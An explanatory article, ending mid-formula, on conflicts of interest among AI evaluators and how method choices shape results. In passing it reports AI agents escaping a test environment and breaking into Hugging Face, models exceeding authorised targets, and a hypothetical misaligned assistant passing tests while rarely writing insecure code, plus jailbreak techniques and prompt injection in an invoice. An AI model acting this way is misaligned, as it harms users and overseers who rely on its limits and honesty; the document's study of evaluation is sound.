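# Conflicts of interest in AI audits and red-teaming, and how to guard against them

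## What are AI audits and red-teaming, and who carries them out?

AI audits and red-teaming are ways of checking whether an AI system is safe and whether the company that developed it has taken the safety measures it claims. Developers do much of this checking themselves. They also bring in outside organisations, often only days or weeks before a new model comes out, and cite their findings when explaining the release to customers and governments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to test the most advanced models.

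### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The person or organisation running the test, called the evaluator, typically gives the model questions or tasks and scores the answers. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on.

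SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a new OpenAI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools DNA manufacturers use to catch hazardous orders. OpenAI switched off its content filters for the test and also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, which lacked the trained tendency to refuse. On most attempts, the railfree version found a known method of evading a commercial screening algorithm, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient in practice. The version intended for launch refused the task. Evaluators ask for the unprotected version because a refusal doesn't show what a person could extract after getting around the safeguards.

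SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards hold, using a set of benign, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts called BioTIER. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. BioTIER is an ordinary evaluation because its prompts are fixed, whereas a red team would adapt to each refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists red-teaming techniques such as long conversations that gradually erode a model's limits and alternative notations for chemical compounds.

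Red-teaming results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. If a model resisted each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts were independent, it would resist a hundred in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report either that the model resisted 99% of attempts or that most attackers succeeded when given a hundred attempts.

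None of these tests shows whether the developer followed its own safety policy. To find out, an auditor would check whether staff ran the required tests on the version that was released, who saw the results, and whether the promised protections were in place before release. This requires logs, internal documents and interviews with staff, because questioning the model can't provide the evidence. But a company with an undemanding policy can comply with it fully and still release a dangerous model, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against outside standards as well as the developers' own claims.

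People often use "audit" loosely for any outside test. Brundage and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring deep access to non-public information, and by that definition no audits of leading AI developers existed yet when they wrote. One of the closest examples they cite is a review by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude models might commit sabotage. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence. It also produced an analysis using an unredacted safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

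### Why "third-party" does not mean independent

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. Developers know their systems best, but they also want to release them, which gives them an interest in a favourable result. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote summarised by Princeton CITP that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves."

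Sources differ on which evaluators outside the developer count as third parties. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes evaluators under contract to the developer as second parties and only independent evaluators as third parties. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) draws a similar line, and counts OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers and, more surprisingly, the UK government's AI Security Institute as second parties. Most developers and evaluators now use "third-party" more broadly, for anyone outside the company. Under this broader definition, the developer may still have chosen the third-party evaluator, set the terms of the work and paid for it.

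The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that developers give to outside evaluators. Evaluators may confirm the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them, or they may test the model with their own methods. They may also supplement the in-house team by designing specialised tests for internal use or providing extra staff during a busy period. A biologist in this third role contributes useful knowledge but may not be checking the developer's claims. If a developer says only "we worked with outside experts", readers can't tell whether those experts did an independent check.

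A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could reasonably be expected to influence an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Bias is the influence itself. An evaluator with a conflict can still report accurately, and one with no ties can make mistakes through haste or poor methods. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products gave it an incentive to keep relations cordial. METR also said it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. The disclosure establishes a conflict, but it is not evidence that any METR finding is wrong.

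Financial auditors draw a related distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact means that the auditor judges without regard to the client's wishes. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would have no reason to doubt it. Because outsiders can observe only the appearance, professional rules forbid certain ties outright instead of asking auditors whether they feel influenced. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will place evaluators inside the company, raises the question of appearance. NPR reported that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies, and that neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The evaluators may be scrupulous, but a reader who learns of the other relationship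 can fairly ask how outsiders could verify that.

### The main kinds of evaluator

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work, and they tend to specialise. METR studies how well models complete long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim. Transluce emphasises "white-box" evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and SecureBio covers biology. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues, who counted both METR and Apollo as nonprofits, put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20.

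Commercial firms sell testing. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor. Vals AI compares models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Faculty, an AI company that also does evaluations, belongs to Accenture, a much larger consulting business with many more clients and so more ties that could create conflicts of interest.

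Governments also run their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues collected. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially less. Both have tested models before release, and developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found. Developers have occasionally assessed one another's models too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

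These organisations are unusual in getting early access. Most people who evaluate AI models, including many academics, use the same public product as any customer.

### One engagement, step by step

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a typical engagement runs, and who holds the decision at each point.

An outside evaluation begins with the developer selecting an evaluator. Participation is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing when to engage outside assessors and how deeply. Evaluators can also decline the work. For example, SecureBio reserves the right in its published principles to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

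The two sides then negotiate a contract on scope, access and publication. Brundage and colleagues found that developers have substantial leverage over these contracts, which are almost always confidential and written from scratch for each engagement. Outsiders therefore rarely learn the terms. Evaluators can protect themselves by refusing certain terms. SecureBio, for example, accepts no funding that depends on the results. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others.

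The developer also decides which version of the model an evaluator can test, for how long, and how much of its workings the evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the model's full internals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio received several checkpoints, or versions saved during development, and relied on a statement that one of them represented the launch version. Time is usually short. For the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) had access from April 2 to April 9. For GPT-6 Astra, NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped to write, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

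SecureBio chose the tests. It ran four sets of difficult biology questions and three sets of longer practical tasks, and its own virologists and molecular biologists questioned the model by hand. OpenAI made suggestions about elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out what a model can do. Such advice can make a test more accurate because the developer knows its model, but it also gives the developer influence over a step that is nominally the evaluator's.

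SecureBio also kept control of the interpretation, which involves more judgement than the tables of scores suggest. The model scored 68% on a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. Unlike that measurement, the view that a successful screening evasion would be inconvenient for a criminal to use is an expert opinion, and a different expert might have put it in more alarming terms or left it out.

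The developer reviews a draft before publication. Under SecureBio's rules, the developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but may not hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Other evaluators may accept weaker terms.

An outside evaluator and the developer can each publish an account of the same work. SecureBio issues its own report where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The developer writes a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, risks and safeguards, and decides how much of the outsider's work to include. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes both OpenAI's own tests and an evaluation that it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests resistance to attack. OpenAI has revised the card several times since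 its release on September 3, 2026, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health test. Other cards give much less detail. Brundage and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. They compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor then checks, though this checking is mostly missing for system cards.

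The developer alone decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that a cycle of tests and fixes leads up to that decision. Outside results are one of several inputs. OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments to decide whether Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. It concluded that the model had, and released it with stronger protections. Outside results sometimes arrive too late to affect the initial release. SecureBio ran its BioTIER test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of organisations, so the 66% figure could influence only later fixes and any wider release.

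### Who relies on the result

The developer is the first user of the results, and it has good reason to want to hear about faults early, while they are still easy to fix. It also sees far more than anyone else, including the full findings and the conditions the evaluator worked under.

Most business customers and public agencies cannot test an advanced model themselves. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI, a member, expects shared methods to make results easier to compare, which a buyer choosing between two models would need. Insurers also have an interest in outside testing, because they cannot sensibly price a risk that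 nobody has measured.

Regulators and developers draw on the same small pool of specialists. SecureBio, for example, tests models for the companies that European law covers, and it also belongs to a consortium that is building biological evaluations for the European Commission over three years.

The public has the least information for judging an audit. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and most people will hear that phrase and never read a report. Accountants have long dealt with the resulting misunderstanding, which they call the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. An AI evaluation usually provides less assurance than that, because it records only what one team found in a particular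 version of a model, with the access and time it had.

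## How do evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate?

Evaluators depend on AI developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and will probably want that permission again for the next one. Some evaluators also sell the developer other services, hire its former staff, or take donations from its investors. The hope of another contract might discourage an evaluator from publishing a harsh conclusion, while a friendship with someone at the developer might only soften the wording.

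### Fees

Paying an evaluator more for a favourable result would be the most obviously corrupting arrangement. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the outcome. Outside the contract for the work itself, Apollo also refuses grants and investments from the organisations it tests. It generally asks them to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry, but it accepts that other payment arrangements may become promising later.

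Even when the fee is flat, the developer has influence because it decides whether to hire the same evaluator again. The evaluator could agree to a narrower scope, or spend less time on questions that look likely to embarrass the developer, without falsifying anything. The pressure to do so depends on how many other clients the evaluator has. A firm with two clients may have to lay off staff if it loses one, while a firm with twenty could more easily absorb the loss. Contracts are usually confidential, so readers of an evaluation can rarely tell how much the evaluator depends on the developer.

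### Free models and computing credits

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. According to CNBC (2026), it took none for its investigation for OpenAI after the company's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But METR uses a great deal of free computing from AI companies, which normally charge for it by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

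A theft gave outsiders a rare indication of how much free credit evaluators receive from developers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to its account with one developer and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use huge numbers of tokens and because it wasn't being billed, which left it without a natural spending limit. The stolen credits were worth more than 4% of METR's 2024 contributions, which totaled $13.6 million according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. The $600,000 measures the thief's use, not METR's, but METR must have a very generous supply of credits to be able to overlook a loss of that size.

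A developer could cut off these credits after an unwelcome report. If the evaluator then had to pay full price, it might run fewer attempts per test and miss things the model can do. Its other work could suffer too. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example that several developers provide free access for its general research, even when it is not evaluating their models. Free access for the evaluation itself is hard to object to, just as nobody expects a factory inspector to pay for entry, but free access for other research is closer to a gift. This helps explain METR's statement, reported by NPR, that its arrangements encourage a "cordial relationship" with the companies.

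### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator with enough money can buy computing power, but it can get an unreleased model only from the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember behind two new state laws on AI auditors, quoted evaluators as telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She then asked what they were avoiding saying. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, so it is evidence that some evaluators fear losing access, but not that any of them has left out a finding.

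METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without staff's knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, each could withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote that it offered this partly because it needed strong working relationships, and that the same need gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

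METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful researcher would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. It is harder to know whether METR would have dropped a flattering claim with equally weak support. If evaluators hold only unfavourable claims to this standard, a report can favour the developer even though every sentence in it is true. Avoiding comparisons also withholds information that would be useful to a customer choosing between two models or a regulator deciding which developer to examine first.

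### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the hope of repeat work can matter even to an evaluator that is likely to keep its client. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that another contract is worth 4 units to the evaluator. After a mild report, the chance of getting it is 90%. After a critical report, it falls to 60%. The critical report therefore costs the evaluator, on average:

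(0.9 − 0.6) × 4 = 1.2 units

Now suppose that the evaluator could soften its finding, and that it would lose 10 units in reputation and future work if anyone exposed this. If the chance of exposure is p, it would lose 10p on average by softening. An evaluator that cared only about these gains and losses would soften the finding whenever 10p is less than 1.2, or when the chance of exposure is below 12%.

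The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average cost of a critical report | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 | 12% |
| Two other developers also take offence, and each becomes 10 percentage points less likely to offer a contract worth 4 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Exposure costs 40 units instead of 10 | 1.2 | 3% |
| The report has no effect on future work | 0 | Softening never pays |

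The chance that an evaluator will be caught softening a finding may well be low. Somebody else would usually need to test the same version of the model with similar access, or see the evaluator's working notes, and few people can do either.

Leaving out professional integrity is a serious flaw in the example. Many evaluators chose this work because they worry about AI risks, and would find it painful to mislead people even if nobody ever found out. If avoiding that discomfort were worth more than 1.2 units to them, they would report candidly however small the chance of exposure. The example also treats softening as a deliberate choice, but research on accountants suggests that people can lean towards a client without realising it, so even great integrity would not protect evaluators from this bias.

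It also assumes that the developer dislikes criticism. A developer that wants to find faults might prefer a tough evaluator, at least in private. But it may be less pleased by public criticism just before a product launch, so an evaluator could be frank in its confidential report and cautious in its published one.

### Other business, shares and ownership

An evaluator that sells the developer something else has more to lose than its testing fee. Accenture, for instance, promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies while it evaluates Anthropic. Suppose the evaluator in the example also had a consulting contract worth 40 units, and a critical report made its renewal just 5 percentage points less likely. The report would then reduce the evaluator's expected income by another 2 units, which is more than the expected loss from the testing contract. The evaluators might never think about the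 consulting contract, but a senior manager responsible for both contracts might. A firm that helped build a developer's safeguards would have a further problem if it later tested them, because it would be judging its own work.

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money if they find a flaw that delays a launch. Apollo removes staff members from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under test. This works well if only a few people hold shares, but less well if the organisation's leaders do, because they still decide pay, promotions and which projects go ahead.

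Selling the shares in advance doesn't remove every problem, because people can still trade on confidential test results. Someone who learned early that a model was unusually capable, or that a fault would delay it, could trade shares in the developer's suppliers and competitors. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of AI research, prohibits its staff from trading on such inside information or in companies on a restricted list. Its policy on personal investments exempts index funds, which spread money across a whole market.

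Ownership gives a company the most control over an evaluator. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and publishes leaderboards that rank Meta's models against those of its rivals. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. An owner could benefit without altering any scores, by influencing which skills a leaderboard covers or how soon a rival's new model appears. It could also let its own engineers see the test questions, which would be harder for outsiders to detect. Meta's stake alone is not evidence that anyone has manipulated a ranking.

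### Job moves and friendships

People move between developers and evaluators. Those who leave a developer for an evaluator bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, such as how the company runs its tests and where it tends to cut corners. They may also still own shares in the company and feel loyal to former colleagues. But some left because they disagreed with the company, and they may judge it more harshly than a stranger would.

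Critics worry about evaluators' staff moving to AI companies, because the companies pay more. Barnes complained that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay made it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator's staff can therefore expect a large raise if they join a company they have tested, and a researcher who hopes to do so might avoid offending its safety team. The same hope also gives researchers a reason to look for flaws that everybody else missed, since finding one is a good way to impress a future employer.

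Evaluators' friendships with a developer's staff are hard to separate from their work. An evaluator's main contact is often a safety researcher at the developer, who may share the evaluator's concerns and may have spent months persuading colleagues to allow the test. An embarrassing report could weaken the researcher's position, so the evaluator might keep the result but summarize it more gently, or give the developer more credit for promised improvements.

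Personal contacts also make some evaluations possible. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal defences from inside the company, in an exercise that METR says an Anthropic employee initiated. Because the field is so small, a rule against all social ties would probably cause evaluators to lose a lot of access and expertise. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to list every potential conflict in a risk assessment and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust" in the result. This works better for a former job or shares than for a friendship, which people may not recognise as a conflict or may not want to describe in public.

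### Donors

Donations let an evaluator avoid charging the companies it tests. METR has been unusually successful at raising them. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024. It lists a wide range of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

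METR has also tightened its rules on who may donate. Barnes once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Under the old rule, METR could have received almost half its funding from people whose shares could lose value because of its reports.

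Donors outside the companies can still have a stake in them. Epoch AI measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Such a donor can influence evaluations without interfering with any report. Funders decide which organisations grow and which close, so over time the field may fill up with evaluators who share the funders' view of what matters. For example, if funders care most about catastrophic risks, evaluators will study pathogens and rogue AI agents more than unfair hiring software. Even if every test were accurate, the public would still get a lopsided picture of the harms.

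### Incentives to raise the alarm

Evaluators can also benefit from making a model sound dangerous. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argued that frightening results appeal to journalists, company founders and social media users, which pressures evaluators to pursue them. Reporters have little interest in how often a model misbehaves, since a headline, as Leicht put it, is "almost as good with 1% as with 50%". But a model that does something alarming once in a hundred attempts, under conditions chosen to provoke it, may pose a very different risk from one that does it half the time in ordinary use.

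A nonprofit that raises money to reduce AI risk needs its donors to believe that the risk is serious. METR's fundraising total is consistent with donors responding to worrying news, but it is not evidence that METR exaggerated anything. Its Frontier Risk Report was fairly measured, and judged that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not make it very hard to shut down.

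Commercial evaluators have their own reasons to emphasise danger. A company that sells safeguards as well as tests can profit from finding a weakness. New laws can also create customers. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who helped draft a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, while involved with Gray Swan, the for-profit testing company. Leicht writes that Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but that by then the bill had arguably lost political support because of it.

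The worked example can include this pressure too. If an alarming report brought in an extra 1.5 units of donations on average, that would more than offset the 1.2 units the evaluator lost by offending the developer. A purely self-interested evaluator would then exaggerate its findings instead of softening them.

The two pressures may distort different parts of a report instead of cancelling out and leaving it accurate. Leicht points out that developers often welcome alarming findings about what their models can do, because a model skilled at hacking or deception sounds powerful, and powerful models attract customers and investors. Developers have much less to gain from reading that they skipped a test or ignored a warning. An evaluator trying to please both its donors and its client could therefore describe a model's abilities dramatically and criticize the company's conduct only gently.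 No study has measured whether this happens, but readers could assess a report's treatment of each subject separately.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The most detailed recent attack on evaluators' independence, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), concerns their donors and staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter on the conditions under which evaluators should work inside AI companies. It demanded, among other things, that the companies use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own members met this standard.

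Bak-Coleman traced many of them to a network of charities and donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and has long funded research on AI risk. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

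Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own reasonable-outsider test by asking how people would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called something like "Cleaner Futures". He doubts that putting a charity between a company's investors and its evaluator removes the investors' influence. He says his argument is about the structure and would stand even if everyone involved had good intentions and had sold their shares.

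Bak-Coleman makes a stronger case that evaluators appear to be influenced than that they are. A map of connections can show that influence is possible, but not how strong it is or which way it pushes, and he does not identify a finding that any evaluator softened. The oil comparison also assumes that the donors would want lenient reports. Many effective altruists fund this field because they fear advanced AI, so their influence could just as easily lead evaluators to overstate the danger. Bak-Coleman dismisses the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, and someone who agrees with him has at least as much reason to worry about exaggeration as about leniency.

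His evidence does undermine the reassurance people often take from agreement among evaluators. If the evaluators share donors, board members and assumptions, they may also share blind spots, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent.

Defenders of the nonprofits reply that donations and reputation protect them. *Why donate?* presents METR's wide range of independent donors as what keeps its evaluations trustworthy. This argument has some merit. An evaluator with thirty donors can survive the loss of one, and METR's supporters include a government institute and large foundations that predate the AI boom. A good reputation is also nearly all an evaluator has to offer, which increases the harm it would suffer if caught in a distortion. In the worked example, raising that harm from 10 to 40 units made softening worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below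 3%.

Reputation protects the public only if someone can catch the distortion, though, and confidential access makes this difficult. A broad set of donors doesn't address Bak-Coleman's point about staff moving between companies and evaluators, or reduce an evaluator's need for unreleased models. METR said it had offered companies a silent exit and contested few redactions because of its working relationships with them. Those relationships provide access that no donor could have supplied.

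## How can choices of method and interpretation change a result?

Every evaluation involves choices about what to test, how hard to push the model and how to describe the outcome, and most of these choices have more than one reasonable answer. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer or a donor could therefore usually reach a milder or more alarming result through defensible decisions, without lying. This can also happen without the evaluator noticing. The table lists the main choices in roughly the order an evaluator faces them.

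| Choice | Favours a reassuring result | Favours an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to test | Tasks that models find hard, such as hands-on laboratory work | Tasks that models do well, such as written biology questions |
| Model version | The launch version with its safeguards | A version without safeguards |
| Elicitation | Generic prompts and few tools | Tools and settings tuned to the model |
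| Attempts | One per task | The best of many |
| Grader | One that misses the same faults as the model | One that gives credit for partial or doubtful successes |
| Runs to exclude | Count successes by cheating as failures | Count them as successes |
| Baseline and threshold | A strong comparison group and a high bar for concern | A weak comparison group and a low bar |
| Wording | "No significant effect" | "We can't rule out a large effect" |

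These directions apply when the test is for a dangerous ability. A developer that advertises that ability may prefer the choices in the right-hand column.

### The risk and the model version

The choice of task can decide an evaluation's headline result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to AI models substantially helped novices solve biology problems on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant improvement on its main measure when novices worked in a real laboratory. Neither kind of test covers the whole risk, because an attacker would have to plan the work and also carry it out by hand. It is still usually reasonable for evaluators to specialise, since they have to leave most risks untested.

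In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) focused more on what the model could do than on whether it would misuse its abilities. METR reasoned that limited ability is currently the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. This priority is sensible if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but someone who doubted that would have wanted more tests of its behaviour.

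Publishing the list of tests in advance can also discourage developers from improving on anything untested. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues modelled a developer that trains its model to score as well as possible. If the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter and always uses a fixed, published set, the developer has no reason to improve on tasks outside that set. Choosing tasks at random and keeping them private encourages broader improvement, although the developer gradually learns what to expect over repeated rounds. This is a mathematical argument with a partly simulated experiment, so it doesn't show how much real developers neglect untested skills.

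An audit concerned with ordinary customers should test the launch version, while one concerned with skilled attackers should test an unprotected version, such as the one SecureBio received. Comparisons become misleading when the versions differ. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards". If Astra also ran without safeguards, the comparison suggests that the model itself behaves better, but if it ran with them, they might explain part of the difference.

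### Elicitation

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its answers to the test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how large this effect can be. It scores models on how few actions they need compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models.

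The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so changing the harness added nearly 36 percentage points. The 99.9% was the best of six results with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing what it had learned. When they retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's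 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it uses the same two settings in its own products, so the results are a fair guide to what its customers can achieve.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal help. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

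In a safety test, weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. An evaluator should generally try at least as hard as a realistic attacker. Trying much harder can overstate the danger, because few criminals have a developer's inside knowledge or could spend the roughly $19,000 that ARC Prize's best Astra run cost.

### The number of attempts

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

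1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

The 40% figure is more relevant to a hacker who can retry easily and see immediately whether an attack has worked. The 5% figure may be fairer for laboratory work, where each attempt can take weeks and a novice may not know which of ten sets of instructions is right.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 5% chance of success. If the 5% is an average over many tasks, the model might instead solve one task in twenty every time and the rest never, and ten attempts would still give 5%. The same uncertainty affects published scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking apart compiled software. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70%, if all the tasks were equally hard, to 99.2%,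 if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

Few attempts can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model behaves safely in all 20 of an evaluator's test runs. To find the highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the evaluator looks for the rate p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

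If a system has no failures in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The upper limit falls to about 1% with 300 clean runs and about 0.3% with 1,000. OpenAI's claim that Astra went out of scope in 0% of cases would be much stronger evidence after 1,000 runs than after 20.

Even a thousand clean test runs can give false confidence if the evaluator makes a convenient assumption about how often a bad model would misbehave. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagined a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, passing 1,000 tests reduces the chance that this one is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it would do so only 0.1% of the time, it would pass all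 the tests about 37% of the time, and the chance that the assistant is misaligned would still be about 27% after passing. Over 10,000 real uses, such a misaligned assistant would produce insecure code about ten times.

### Graders that share a model

A person or an AI model has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Human experts are slow and expensive, and they may disagree, so many evaluators use AI models as graders. This is often the only practical way to mark thousands of long answers. Evaluators can check the AI grader by having people mark a sample of the same answers.

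An AI grader is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that auditors need technical independence as well as freedom from the developer's money and control. An outside firm could be financially independent but use the developer's model to look for faults. If a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice fooled the developer's model, it might fool the auditor's copy too.

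The mathematics is straightforward. Suppose that the model and the AI auditor each miss a fraction p of faults, and that ρ measures how closely their misses are correlated, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss a fault is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

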